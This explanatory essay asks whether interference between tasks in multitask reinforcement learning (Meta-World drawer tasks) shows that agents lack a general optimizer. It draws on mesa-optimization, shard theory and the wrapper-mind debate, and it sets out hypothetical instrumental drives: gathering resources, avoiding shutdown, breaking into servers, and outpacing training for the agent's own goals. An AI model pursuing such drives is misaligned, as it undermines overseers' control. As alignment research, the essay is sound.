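# Does interference between tasks show that agents trained on many goals lack a single general optimizer?

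## What the record of interference is said to show

Multitask reinforcement learning uses reward to train one agent on several tasks, with an input that identifies the current task. Researchers often study it on Meta-World, a collection of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. One task is to open a drawer, and another is to close one. The Farama Foundation's *Benchmark Descriptions* lists both in Meta-World's ten-task test, in which one neural network learns all ten tasks together.

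A network trained on many tasks often ends up worse at some of them than networks trained on each task alone. Engineers treat this interference as a nuisance to remove, but it might also be evidence of what such networks learn. Perhaps an agent with many goals acquires a separate habit for each of them and never develops the all-purpose planner that some AI safety researchers fear. The strength of this evidence depends on how the training works and on several further premises.

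### Two drawers and one network

Opening and closing a drawer involve the same arm and table, and in both tasks the hand must first reach the drawer. The tasks then differ in which way the drawer has to move and in the skills they require. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) classes closing a drawer with the tasks that need only force on an object, while opening one combines force with grasping and manipulation.

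At each time step the agent receives a state, which is a list of numbers for such things as the position of the hand and of the drawer. It then picks an action, a small movement of the arm. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, written π(a|s): the probability of action a in state s. After each action the environment returns a reward, a single number. In Meta-World's newer reward functions this number lies between 0 and 10 and rises as the arm gets closer to finishing the job. Training aims to raise the expected sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for a little less:

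J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

Here, a task is one reward function together with its environment, and a goal is what the agent is told to achieve in it. The two drawer tasks share their possible states and actions but reward opposite outcomes, so the state alone may not determine the right action. If the drawer is half open and the hand is touching it, pulling is right for one task and pushing for the other. The designers therefore append a task input to the state. This input is a string of ten numbers, one per task, with a 1 for the current task and a 0 for the rest. The policy becomes π(a|s,z), where z is the task input, and training now optimizes the average of J over all the tasks.

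One network computes this policy for every task. Its behavior depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how strongly each unit affects the next. For each task, training calculates a gradient, the direction in weight space in which that task's loss (a measure of how badly the agent is doing) rises fastest. A small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the total loss as the sum of the tasks' losses, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients. Each training step uses this sum to make one update for all the tasks, because a weight has only one value at a time and cannot go up for opening and down for closing.

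In an invented example, a network with two weights is learning to open and close drawers, and the gradient is (4, 1) for opening and (−1, 1) for closing. The sum is (3, 2). A step of 0.01 against this sum lowers the loss on opening by about 0.14 but raises the loss on closing by about 0.01. If the network were learning only to close drawers, a step of the same size would lower that loss by 0.02. The two gradients have the same sign for the second weight but opposite signs for the first, where the sum takes the sign of the opening gradient because it is larger.

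Yu and colleagues call two gradients conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative. In the example it is about −0.51. Gradient conflict describes a single moment of training. Interference is a wider term for any harm that training on one task does to learning or performance on another. Negative transfer is narrower and means that an agent trained on several tasks does worse on one of them than it would if trained on that task alone. Positive transfer is the reverse, as when practice at closing drawers helps the arm to find the handle.

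The task input lets the network separate the two tasks to some extent. The weights leading out of the "close" entry receive no update from opening, because that entry is 0 whenever the arm is opening. The network can use these weights to learn to respond differently to the same drawer. But both tasks pass through the same deeper layers and adjust the same weights there.

Most agents that researchers test on Meta-World contain two kinds of network. The actor, or policy, chooses actions. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given action in a given state, and training uses these estimates to improve the actor. The drawer problem affects the critic too, because pulling the handle earns a lot of reward in one task and very little in the other. Tasks can therefore interfere in the actor, the critic or both.

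### Why it would matter whether there is one optimizer

The fear behind the question is that an agent trained on many goals might develop a single procedure for achieving goals in general, and with it some drives that serve nearly any goal.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) supplied much of the vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible actions, plans or similar options for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. The definition depends on internal structure, so a bottle cap that reliably keeps water in a bottle is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, a trained network may perform well only because the training process, itself an optimizer, has tuned it well. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network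 that also runs its own search a mesa-optimizer, and they call the alternative "a network of highly-tuned heuristics".

A network trained to open and close drawers could work in either way. It might learn two responses, a pull triggered by the "open" input and a push triggered by the "close" input, each with its own adjustments for the hand's position. Or it might learn a model of how drawers slide, take the desired drawer position as an input, predict the results of various movements and choose the best. The first network has a collection of goal-specific behaviors with no common search procedure. The second has a goal-general optimizer, which is a single learned procedure that searches for actions to achieve whatever goal it is given.

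The difference is harmless in a robot arm, but it might not be in a much more capable agent, because some steps are useful for almost any goal. Most projects go better if the agent has more money or computing power and is not switched off. A procedure that looks for whatever works could find these steps repeatedly under quite different instructions. The result would be a shared drive, a tendency that the agent shows under many goals, including goals that do not call for it. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a system could end up with a powerful optimization procedure that its programmers never intended, and then take extreme actions well outside its job.

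The online dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism* shows why this question matters. One participant holds that a highly capable AI will have long-term goals that stay fixed across contexts. The other, Matt, takes this to mean an AI that would very likely want to seize resources, and doubts that a highly capable AI has to be like that. Matt suggests that an AI able to carry out a six-month machine learning research project might know how to break into a server and take over more processors, yet see no reason to, because it is skilled at pursuing goals only in research. If training on many goals reliably produced agents like this, one of the main reasons to fear capable agents would be weaker.

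### The argument in five premises

Interference between tasks is said to support the reassuring conclusion that agents trained on many goals lack a single general optimizer. The argument can be reconstructed in five premises, which combine engineers' reports about training with alignment theorists' proposals about the internals of trained agents.

1. Training a network on several tasks together often makes it worse at some of them than training on each task alone.
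2. The harm comes from conflicting demands on the weights that the tasks share.
3. A goal-general optimizer would mostly gain from each added goal, because every goal would exercise and improve the same search procedure.
4. The remedies that work keep the tasks apart, in separate weights, separate modules or separate training runs.
5. The pattern holds in larger systems, including language models that learn by reinforcement in several domains, such as mathematics and coding.

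Conclusion: agents trained on many goals are collections of goal-specific behaviors, without shared drives.

The argument depends mostly on the first and third premises. If the arm were learning one planner for both drawer tasks, practice at closing would teach it how drawers slide, which would also help with opening. If practice at closing instead makes the arm worse at opening, then it is presumably not learning one planner. The second premise is meant to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as too little training on each task. The fourth adds separate support, because if performance recovers once the tasks no longer share weights, a common procedure was of little use to them. The fifth extends the argument from robot arms to the systems that people worry about.

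The conclusion makes one claim about structure and another about drives. Inferring the second from the first requires assuming that a drive common to many goals needs a common procedure to produce it. This assumption is missing from the list.

### Who holds which part

Yu and colleagues wrote in 2020 that learning many tasks at once sometimes gives worse overall performance, and uses data less efficiently, than learning them one by one. They proposed the cause in premise 2 as a hypothesis, with conditions, and built a method called gradient surgery to remove the conflicting part of each task's gradient. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews, in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024), still describe earlier work as conjecturing that the damage comes from difficulties in optimizing several objectives at once.

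A family of designs can be cited for premise 4. Yu and colleagues mention several algorithms that train a separate model on each task and then distill the results by training one final model on the separate models' outputs. Other designs divide up the network itself. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) surveys four of these. The simplest gives every task its own output layer. Soft Modularization routes each task through the network along its own mixture of paths; its designers doubted that every task's gradient should reach every weight. PaCo, short for "parameter-compositional", builds each task's weights from a shared set of parameters and a small vector that only that task updates. MOORE passes the state through a group of expert subnetworks and combines their output with information about the task. All these designs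 are meant to raise success rates.

Yu and colleagues also come closest to premise 5. They suspected that conflicting gradients would be common in other settings, including imitation learning with many goals and language processing.

Premise 3 comes less directly from the literature. Hubinger and colleagues argue that search generalizes well across diverse environments because it can work out the best action for each new case, and that diverse training should therefore favor mesa-optimizers. Their claim is about which kind of network training will find. The reconstruction extends it to a prediction about how performance changes during training when someone adds another goal.

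In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) defend at least the first half of the conclusion on other grounds. They argue against the idea that an AI has a "goal slot" attached to a separate engine for achieving whatever the slot contains. In their view, an AI learns many heuristics, each active in its own context, and people attribute goals to it as a way to classify the resulting behavior. They argue that a goal slot would hurt performance, because a network trained end to end for a particular task generally does better than one put together from reusable modules.

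For the theory behind this they quote Beren Millidge, whose essay *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) comes nearest to explaining why training should produce specialists. Millidge considers an agent with three detachable parts: a model of the world, a planner, and a reward function to rank the planner's predictions. If the reward function were swapped for a new one, the agent would pursue the new goal at once. But planning afresh at every step takes an enormous amount of computation, and the world model would have to retain information that is useless for the present goal in case a later goal needs it. Agents that learn a policy directly avoid both problems but are less flexible, because a policy learned for one reward function may be very bad for another. Millidge sees a range of compromises between full separation and full specialization, with real systems at different points along it.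 The argument rests on these computation and storage requirements and makes no use of gradient conflict.

The post *Clarifying mesa-optimization* also takes a middle position. It predicts that a general-purpose language model playing chess will use refined heuristics, some containing small pieces of search, rather than a separate internal optimizer.

Shard theory is the most developed account of agents as collections of learned responses. Quintin Pope, who coauthored the 2024 essay, proposed it with Alex Turner, at first as a theory of people. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarizes their proposal that human values are influences on decisions that form when an experience is rewarding, and that each is active in certain contexts. A 2023 interview with Pope on the podcast AXRP covered whether superhuman AI would pursue one coherent objective or look "more like a mishmash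 of contextually activated desires".

David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, applies the idea to reinforcement learners in general. Reward strengthens whatever computations were active shortly before it arrived. A baby who happens to get a lollipop into his mouth becomes more likely to reach for bright red disks. Over time, the many small circuits formed this way join into larger ones, called shards. The result is close to a collection of goal-specific behaviors, but Udell expects the shards to bargain with one another as they become more sophisticated. They may also all draw on a single model of the world. In the limit of perfect bargaining, the agent would act much as if it were maximizing one blended utility function. So a supporter of shard theory could accept the first half of the conclusion and still expect a capable agent to eventually behave rather like a single optimizer.

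## One general optimizer or many separate behaviors

An agent can behave much like a single optimizer without containing one, so a definition that separates the two hypotheses has to describe what happens inside the network.

### Two ways to choose an action

Let s be the state, as before, and let g be a goal, such as a target position for the drawer. A goal-general optimizer has a model M, which predicts the result of taking action a in state s, and a scoring rule U, which rates that result against the goal. It chooses

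a* = argmax U(M(s, a), g)

where argmax picks the highest-scoring of the actions, or whole plans, that the network considers. Suppose the drawer is 10 centimeters open and the goal is 4 centimeters. The network considers pushing by 2, pushing by 6 and pulling by 3. It predicts that these moves would leave the drawer 8, 4 and 13 centimeters open, so it pushes by 6. If the goal changes to 13 centimeters, the same calculation selects the pull. The weights stay as they were, and the agent needs no further training.

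A collection of goal-specific behaviors, such as one response for "open the drawer" and another for "close the drawer", works more like a list of rules. Neither response involves predicting where the drawer will end up and comparing that with a target. An agent with only these two has no response for the goal of leaving the drawer 4 centimeters open.

A network could also have some features of the optimizer and lack others. It might learn one search for opening drawers and another for closing them. That network would still count as a collection, because the two searches share no weights. Or it might use the same reaching movement for both tasks and then branch into a pull or a push. The tasks would share most of their computation, but none of it would be search.

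A thermostat is a more awkward case because it reaches any target temperature without comparing options. A network could treat drawers the same way, pushing whenever the drawer is further out than the target and pulling whenever it is further in. This single procedure would work for every drawer position, including those not seen in training, but it would not be an optimizer. If a cup blocked the drawer, it would keep pushing. Only a procedure that considers alternatives could discover that moving the cup first would help. People fear general optimizers because of this ability to find unexpected means.

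A goal-general optimizer is also a narrower idea than a mesa-optimizer, which needs only one objective. A network that searched for good chess moves and could do nothing else would be a mesa-optimizer but not a goal-general one. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and that it would be hard to tell whether a given model is an optimizer because researchers can see so little of how networks work.

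### Between the extremes

Several designs lie between a pure optimizer and a pure collection. In one, separate goal behaviors share a model of the world. LawrenceC's December 2022 outline of shard theory ascribes a version of this design to the theory. An agent learns a single world model, largely by predicting its experience, and its shards' goals mostly come to concern things in that model. A baby's "juice shard" favors plans that involve juice, as the baby understands it, rather than simply chasing a sweet taste. In the drawer network, one part would predict how drawers slide, and two separate responses would use its predictions. Practice at closing drawers would then improve the predictions used for opening them, producing positive transfer without a common search anywhere in the network.

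An agent might also have a shared planner that leaves much of the work to learned shortcuts. Hubinger and colleagues noted in 2019 that the best programs for Go, chess and shogi combined a hand-written tree search with learned heuristics. Training alone might produce a similar mixture, where a planner decides to clear the cup away before opening the drawer and learned shortcuts control the arm movements.

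In his interview on AXRP, Quintin Pope says roughly that people have a learned tendency to come up with certain plans, and that they can also compare plans and prefer one to another. Asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, they think first of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion that throws out her corpse, although that would also get her out. On this account, people do search for plans, but they mostly choose among options that past learning has already made seem reasonable.

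In another design, several behaviors are active at once and an arbiter settles what the agent does. Shard theory also allows for this. According to LawrenceC, shards make "bids" to a planner rather than voting on actions directly. If bringing juice to mind has tended to lead to plans that end in juice, reinforcement will teach the juice shard to bring it to mind at good moments. By default, the shards do no planning of their own. The theory does not specify how the planner works or how it weighs the bids. This is a large gap for the present question, because a planner that can work out how to satisfy any bid is itself a goal-general optimizer, whereas if the planner only lets the strongest habit through, the agent is a collection of separate behaviors.

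### A toy model of when search pays

Hubinger and colleagues give a small model of when training would favor search. They measure optimization in bits. Each bit halves the set of candidate policies, so ten bits narrow 1,024 candidates to one. This narrowing can happen during training, as the training process tunes the network's responses, or later, if the trained network does some searching of its own.

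Suppose the training process has P bits to spend, a quantity roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The environment consists of N different instances, each of which needs its own policy. Building a search that contributes x bits whenever the network runs costs f(x) bits of training. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning, and training has to spread them over all N instances. The search needs no such spreading, because the network can direct all of it at the instance in front of it. Each instance therefore receives (P − f(x))/N bits from tuning and x bits from search, and the model assumes that training finds the x that makes the total as large as possible:

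maximize (P − f(x))/N + x, subject to f(x) ≤ P

The paper leaves f unspecified. For a numerical example, let f(x) = x² and P = 10,000. A small increase in x then adds the same amount to each instance but reduces its tuning by 2x/N times that amount. The two effects balance at x = N/2, if that is within the budget.

| Instances (N) | Bits from tuning, per instance | Bits from search, per instance | Total | Total if the network never searches |
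|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 997.5 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 75 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

With ten instances, search is barely worthwhile. From 116 instances on, it supplies more than tuning does, and at 200 it uses the whole training budget. Beyond 200, the budget allows no more search, so x stays at 100. As the number of instances rises from ten to 200, the total for each instance falls from about 1,000 bits to 100. An agent can therefore do worse at each task even as it relies more on search, which affects what we can infer from interference.

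The result depends on strong assumptions. One is that every instance needs a completely distinct policy. The two drawer tasks violate this assumption because both begin by reaching for the drawer, so tuning that improves the reach helps with both. Such overlap weakens the case for search. The model also assumes that the effort needed to build a search does not depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same in any environment, though they grant that the independence will not be complete. The amount of computation available when the network runs also limits x.

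They also call their definition of N "somewhat vague". In Meta-World's ten-task test, N could be 10. If each starting position of each object counts as a separate instance, N is enormous, but most of those instances need nearly the same policy. Without a rule for which count to use, nobody can use the model to predict whether agents trained on a robot benchmark will search.

Training may also be unable to reach the best solution. The formula picks the best x directly, whereas gradient descent moves in small steps, each of which must usually improve performance. Hubinger and colleagues call this issue reachability, and they point out that a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before any of it is useful.

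A change to the example shows how much this matters. Suppose that any search uses 2,500 bits up front, in addition to x², and that N is 150. Without search, each instance gets about 67 bits. With the best search, it gets 87.5. But if the network has used the 2,500 bits and not yet built any useful search, each instance gets only 50, and it gets back to 67 only when the search supplies about 19 bits. A training process that accepted only improvements would therefore never start building the search. Real training does not improve at every step and can sometimes cross such a dip, but how wide a dip it can cross is an empirical question.

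### Does enough diversity force a general optimizer?

The toy model counts bits without representing what the agent uses them for. Thane Ruthenis makes a more ambitious argument in the online essay *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*. A wrapper-mind is an agent with one fixed goal that all its skills and subgoals serve. A goal-general optimizer instead pursues whatever goal it receives. But a wrapper-mind in a complicated world would need something like a goal-general optimizer inside it, because its one goal would require different subgoals in different circumstances.

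Ruthenis concedes that explicit optimization is slow and that shallow heuristics often do as well in much less time. A calculator, for example, does arithmetic correctly without having any goals. In more complex environments, a group of shards may together approximate the goal that the training reward, R, favors. But if the agent keeps moving between very different environments, some of them entirely new to it, a fixed set of heuristics will not be enough. Any such set in effect pursues a proxy for R, and in at least one of these environments the proxy will differ from R. The agent will do badly there, and training will correct it. Ruthenis concludes that only an agent that represents R explicitly and works out how to achieve it in each new environment will avoid correction everywhere.

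A second step is supposed to explain why such an agent would pursue nothing else. Some environments will offer barely enough resources to succeed, so any resources the agent spends on another goal or fails to pick up will cost it reward. Training will therefore remove competing goals and instill a drive to gather whatever is useful. Ruthenis does not expect real training to produce a clean wrapper-mind, only to push agents in that direction and perhaps stop halfway, as it did with humans.

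Commenters on the essay disputed several steps in this argument. One said the essay conflates how an agent's motivation is structured with what the agent is motivated to pursue. A clever wrapper-mind that wanted something merely correlated with R could get through training just as well as one that wanted R itself, so selection by reward cannot show that the agent will want R. Good behavior in training doesn't establish the structure either, since many kinds of agent behave alike in training and differently outside it. The same commenter suspected a tautology. If the answer to every counterexample is that the environments were not diverse enough, then "diverse enough" just means diverse enough to produce the predicted result.

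Another reply is that training does not correct a set of shards that already succeeds in every training scenario. If the shards win at chess when the task is chess and cross the room when the task is to cross the room, they earn full reward, so the gradient is zero. The same is true of a network with two flawless drawer responses. A general optimizer would also receive no correction, but that does not imply that anything pulls the network toward one.

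Ruthenis answered with a dilemma. If the set of shards does as well as an optimizer in every situation, it is an optimizer for practical purposes. If it does worse somewhere, training will improve it, provided a series of small improvements exists. The second case therefore depends on whether such a series exists, which is the reachability problem again. The first case doesn't establish that the shards have the structure of an optimizer, which was the point in dispute, because "for practical purposes" describes behavior on the training scenarios.

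Training does not correct every shortfall, because it can respond only to what the agent actually does. One commenter imagined taking a strong chess program and rewarding it only for marching its king out unprotected toward the enemy pawns. The program has learned to protect its king, so it never makes the moves that would earn the reward, and there is nothing to reinforce. In another of the commenter's examples, a boat in the racing game CoastRunners scores points early in training by circling in a lagoon. Reinforcement makes the circling more frequent, and the boat then seldom reaches the finish line. To correct such shortfalls, an agent trained in a wide range of environments would also have to try a wide range of behavior in each, including behavior it has learned to avoid.

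Under this pressure, Ruthenis restated the argument in terms of memory. If the environment is so varied that the heuristics it requires do not fit in the agent's memory, the agent must produce new heuristics as it goes, and training will have to build a generator of heuristics. Ruthenis now claimed less about the generator's structure, allowing that it might be a fixed wrapper, something that emerges from many shards, or something more convoluted than either.

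The first commenter accepted the generator but disputed its aim and its control over the heuristics. Ruthenis expected training to shape it so that the heuristics it produced served R, if only imperfectly. The commenter saw no reason to expect this, and thought an agent with such general machinery could probably outpace the training process and use it for its own goals. Ruthenis also thought the generator would have to overrule the heuristics when they stopped serving R. The commenter saw no reason why shards could not use the generator temporarily, store the new heuristics and carry on as before. A rule such as "in a strange situation, think about how to get back to a familiar one" could determine when to use it.

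By this stage both sides accept that a general procedure can serve many goals, at least for sufficiently capable agents in sufficiently varied environments. They disagree about whether R, or any other single goal, controls it. The commenter also gives a reason to expect positive transfer: skill at devising new heuristics should carry over from the savanna to the classroom and the workplace, because the same regularities underlie all three. So someone can reject the wrapper-mind and still expect training on many goals to improve one common ability, as it would in an optimizer under premise 3 of the reconstructed argument. But the commenter doubted that extreme diversity would work at all. With enough randomization, the policy might swing back and forth without ever forming stable influences on its decisions.

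### Goals that depend on context

Shard theory describes in more detail what agents would be like if the critics of wrapper-minds are right. An agent trained on many tasks would want different things in different situations, and its history of rewards would explain what it wants in each. LawrenceC notes that the theory has neither a very precise definition of a shard nor a procedure for identifying the shards in a given agent, but thinks researchers should be able to identify them in small agents.

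Shard theory predicts that some shards will become more strategic than others. A health shard may steer a person away from the candy store, so the candy shard never becomes active and gets no more reinforcement. Over time, shards that pursue their goals in every context gain control, and those that only react to immediate surroundings lose influence. In David Udell's overview, the shards reach something like a single utility function by bargaining, whereas in this outline a few shards reach it by depriving the rest of reinforcement. One reader of the outline therefore asked why an outright agent would not eventually win and make the shards obsolete. Another replied that the agent would still consist of shards, because they would make up both its planning and its evaluation of plans.

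That reply shows a weakness in the theory as a rival to the single optimizer. LawrenceC observes that one can almost always divide a policy into fragments, even the policy of a perfectly rational maximizer of one utility function. Finding that a network consists of many pieces, each active at certain times, would therefore not favor either hypothesis. The informative claim is that the pieces have different goals, which LawrenceC doubts because it does not match LawrenceC's own inner experience. LawrenceC also accepts a version of the argument from diversity. As training covers more kinds of task, fewer accidental features will coincide perfectly with reward, and agents that aim at those features should lose out to agents that aim at reward directly.

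In the AXRP interview, Pope raises a more basic doubt about the single optimizer. He says that goals, insofar as they exist in the world, are more or less exclusively products of learning in brains and artificial networks, and he is somewhat inclined to think that no process could align a system to an arbitrary goal. He attributes the opposite intuition to introspection by people whose ways of thinking did not predict deep learning. If he is right, it is a mistake to look for a network that accepts any goal at all. But a goal-general optimizer as defined above needs only a broad range of goals, such as every position of a drawer or every request a user might type, and Pope's remarks do not rule that out.

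### The cost of searching

These arguments all weigh the benefits of search against what it takes to build, but search also takes computation to run. Hubinger and colleagues' second argument for expecting optimizers is that search is compact. For a long maze, a general method for finding a way through mazes takes fewer words to describe than a list of every turn. A training process that favors simple solutions might therefore find the general method even if it only ever saw one maze. But they also expect a penalty on running time to work against search, because computing the answers in advance shortens the running time. They add that for many models of their day, which took far more computation to train than to run, it seemed better to leave most of the optimization to training.

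Critics of the compactness argument take this concession much further. Human programmers like short programs because their own time is expensive, and the shortest program for a hard problem is often a search with a simple objective. Gradient descent, however, works within a network whose size the designers have fixed, which also limits how many steps the network can perform before it must act. If the network uses some of those steps for search, it has fewer left for computing a better direct response.

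If a 50-layer network needs five layers to predict the result of one movement, it can predict at most ten movements ahead, which leaves no layers for choosing between the outcomes. It can evaluate alternatives in parallel, but each takes up part of every layer and some of the memory for intermediate results. A network that has stored good responses can use all 50 layers to refine one. On this view, training in the usual way should mostly produce bundles of heuristics, however long their description. Beren Millidge's case against detachable planners, described earlier, also relied on the amount of computation needed to plan afresh at every step.

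Part of the disagreement is about the word "search". If it means listing many possible actions and evaluating each, it takes too much computation. Defenders of the optimizer hypothesis usually mean any general method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a good solution. People solve hard problems while considering only a few complete solutions, and spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies. A network could do something similar with a modest amount of computation. It would still fit the definition at the start of this section, which requires the network to compare options by how well they serve the goal but doesn't require many options.

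Stored responses use resources too, because they take up weights. More varied tasks need more weights, which was the point of Ruthenis's restatement. Whether search or stored responses are more efficient therefore depends on the system. Search is of little use in a robot controller that must choose a small movement at every time step, for ten tasks that it has practiced over and over. Hubinger and colleagues expected the ability to save intermediate results and return to them to favor optimizers, because it gives the network more time to finish a computation. Language models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer have this ability. The argument against search based on the computation it uses is therefore strongest for the robot-arm agents in which researchers have most often studied interference, and weaker for the systems that the conclusion is supposed to reassure people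 about.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The two hypotheses can imply the same behavior on the training tasks, so distinguishing them requires other evidence. Researchers can add a goal to the training and look for transfer, or give the trained agent a goal it has never had. They can also examine the network to see which computations occur under several goals, or disable part of it to see which abilities suffer (ablation).

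Testing an agent on an unseen goal requires an input that can express that goal, such as a target position or a sentence of instructions. Meta-World's ten-number task input cannot do this, because each number stands for a task the agent has already trained on. Even with a suitable input, the goal would have to call for an untrained kind of action, such as moving the cup, because the thermostat-like controller would handle new drawer positions as well as an optimizer would.

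The predictions below follow from the definitions and describe tendencies. The intermediate designs share many of them with one extreme or the other.

| Hypothesis | Transfer from an added goal | Unseen goals | Ablation | Shared computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-general optimizer | Mostly positive, because each goal exercises the same search | Succeeds without further training, if the input can express the goal | Damage to the search harms every goal | The same search runs under every goal |
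| Shared planner with learned shortcuts | Positive for planning; shortcuts may interfere | Often succeeds, but less smoothly than on familiar goals | Damage to the planner harms unfamiliar goals most; damage to a shortcut harms the tasks that use it | Planning is common to all goals, but familiar tasks may bypass it |
| Shared world model with separate goal behaviors | Positive for prediction; behaviors may interfere | Fails at first, then learns quickly | Damage to the model harms every goal; damage to a behavior harms its own goal | Predictions are common; the choice of action is separate |
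| Competing behaviors with an arbiter | Mixed, depending on how often the goals compete in the same situations | Produces a blend of old behaviors, which may or may not fit | Loss of one behavior removes one influence; damage to the arbiter disturbs many goals | The arbiter is common; the behaviors are separate |
| Collection of goal-specific behaviors | Little benefit beyond common skills, and harm where behaviors compete for weights | Fails, or repeats the nearest trained behavior | Damage harms some goals and spares others | Only perception and simple skills, such as reaching, are common |

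## Negative transfer and how it is measured

Researchers can test what an added goal does to performance without looking inside a network. They train agents on different sets of tasks and compare the scores. Let Pᵢ(joint) be the performance on task i of an agent that learned the whole set, and Pᵢ(single) the performance of a specialist that learned only task i. Transfer to task i is then

Tᵢ = Pᵢ(joint) − Pᵢ(single)

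If the joint agent closes the drawer in 80% of its attempts and a drawer-closing specialist does so in 90%, transfer to that task is −10 percentage points, which is negative transfer.

Every task has its own Tᵢ, but papers mostly report averages across tasks. *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) defines negative transfer between two tasks as a lower average reward from one policy for both tasks than from two separate policies. A pair would meet this definition if joint training raised the reward on one task by 20 points and lowered it on the other by 30.

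### The choice of baseline

The formula doesn't specify how much practice the specialist gets or how large its network is. Suppose a joint agent has 10 million weights, practices each of ten tasks for 1 million steps, and then closes the drawer 80% of the time. Suppose also that computation per step is proportional to the number of weights. Ten specialists, one per task, could then serve as the baseline in at least three ways.

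| What the comparison equalizes | Weights per specialist | Steps per specialist | Specialist's success at closing | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples per task | 1 million | 1 million | 70% | +10 |
| Total computation, with the extra spent on practice | 1 million | 10 million | 90% | −10 |
| Network size | 10 million | 1 million | 84% | −4 |

In the first row, the ten specialists together have as many weights as the joint agent but use only a tenth of its computation, and joint training appears to help. If the specialists use the rest of that computation for more practice, as in the second row, they overtake the joint agent. In the third row, each specialist has the same practice as the joint agent and a network of the same size, so the ten specialists together have ten times its weights.

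An engineer with a fixed computing budget may care most about the second row. The third row is the most relevant to the question about optimizers, because the specialist and the joint agent differ only in whether the network is also trained on other tasks. But the joint agent has to learn ten tasks with a network the same size as the one a specialist uses for one task, so limited capacity could cause some of the harm.

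Published comparisons are often less well controlled. *AMAGO-2* (Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues, 2024) trained one agent on 27 memory tasks and scaled its scores by those of single-task specialists. Each specialist trained for 15 million steps, while the joint agent had 100 million steps for all 27 tasks, or about 3.7 million each, and only about half of these trained it on reward. A gap between their scores would therefore be weak evidence about transfer. The joint agent also had no task input, so the researchers gave it a free first attempt to work out which task it faced, which a specialist never has to do.

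### Forgetting, slow learning and failure to generalize

Forgetting is one of several problems that can look like negative transfer. An agent that first learns to open drawers and then practices only closing them may lose the ability to open them. This comes from training in sequence, whereas in joint training the agent keeps practicing both tasks. The training method can also affect the two problems differently. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) reports that language models trained in successive stages collapsed under supervised fine-tuning, which uses example answers, but kept improving under reinforcement learning.

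A joint agent may also score lower simply because it learns more slowly. Suppose a specialist scores 90%, and a joint agent reaches 80% after a million steps per task and 90% after two million. The joint agent has a deficit at the first checkpoint but not at the second. Researchers cannot distinguish slow learning from a lasting loss with a single score, so they need to check whether the learning curve has leveled off.

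Failure to generalize concerns tasks that were not in the training set. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) describes a network trained on two tasks to edit the actions of an existing robot policy. Success on those two tasks rose from 18% to 87%, but success on 18 other tasks fell from 23.0% to 5.4%. The paper calls this negative transfer too, but Tᵢ as defined here does not cover it, because the network was never trained on the 18 tasks. Training on 16 and then 112 tasks reduced the harm, so it came from training on too few tasks, whereas interference is supposed to come from training on too many.

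### Meta-World and its versions

*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) presents a benchmark designed so that positive transfer should be possible. All 50 tasks use the same simulated Sawyer arm and combine reaching, pushing and grasping. The state is always 39 numbers covering the hand, up to two objects, the previous time step and the target position. MT10 uses ten of the tasks, and MT50 uses all 50. The agent usually gets the task input described earlier, a one-hot label, and its score is its average success rate on the tasks it trained on.

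Meta-World's designers checked that existing algorithms could learn each task on its own, then used several standard algorithms to train agents on many tasks jointly. Soft actor-critic (SAC) averaged 68.3% success on the ten tasks of MT10 and 38.5% on the 50 tasks of MT50, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) rose from 30.5% to 35.4%. SAC's drop doesn't by itself show that the 40 extra tasks did harm, because the two averages cover different tasks and the added ones may be harder. Measuring the effect of the extra tasks would require comparing the MT10 and MT50 agents on the original ten tasks.

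Comparing results between papers is harder still, because Meta-World has had two sets of reward functions. Under the first, the reward for picking up and placing an object could reach about 1,200 per step. The second, described earlier, has a maximum of 10. It replaced the first without clear documentation, and papers then compared results across the two. In *Meta-World+*, McLean and colleagues reran three of the specialized designs introduced earlier under both sets. The first column below gives the MT10 success rates, in percent, that a 2024 paper had listed side by side.

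| Method | As published | Rerun, older rewards | Rerun, newer rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

PaCo beats Soft Modularization by almost 14 points in the published figures. Soft Modularization wins when both are trained with the same rewards, by 45 points under the older set and by 11 under the newer one. The tasks and success criteria were the same throughout, so PaCo's apparent advantage came from the units of reward rather than from how it shares weights.

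Papers also differ in episode length and in whether they fix or vary the positions of objects and targets. *Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Cross-Task Policy Guidance* (2025) lengthened episodes from 150 to 200 steps after testing Meta-World's hand-written controllers. At 150 steps, these controllers exceeded 90% success on only 42 of the 50 tasks, and their success rate on one task, disassembling an object, was 50%. At 200 steps, they exceeded 90% on all 50. A learning agent that failed at disassembly under the shorter limit might just have run out of time.

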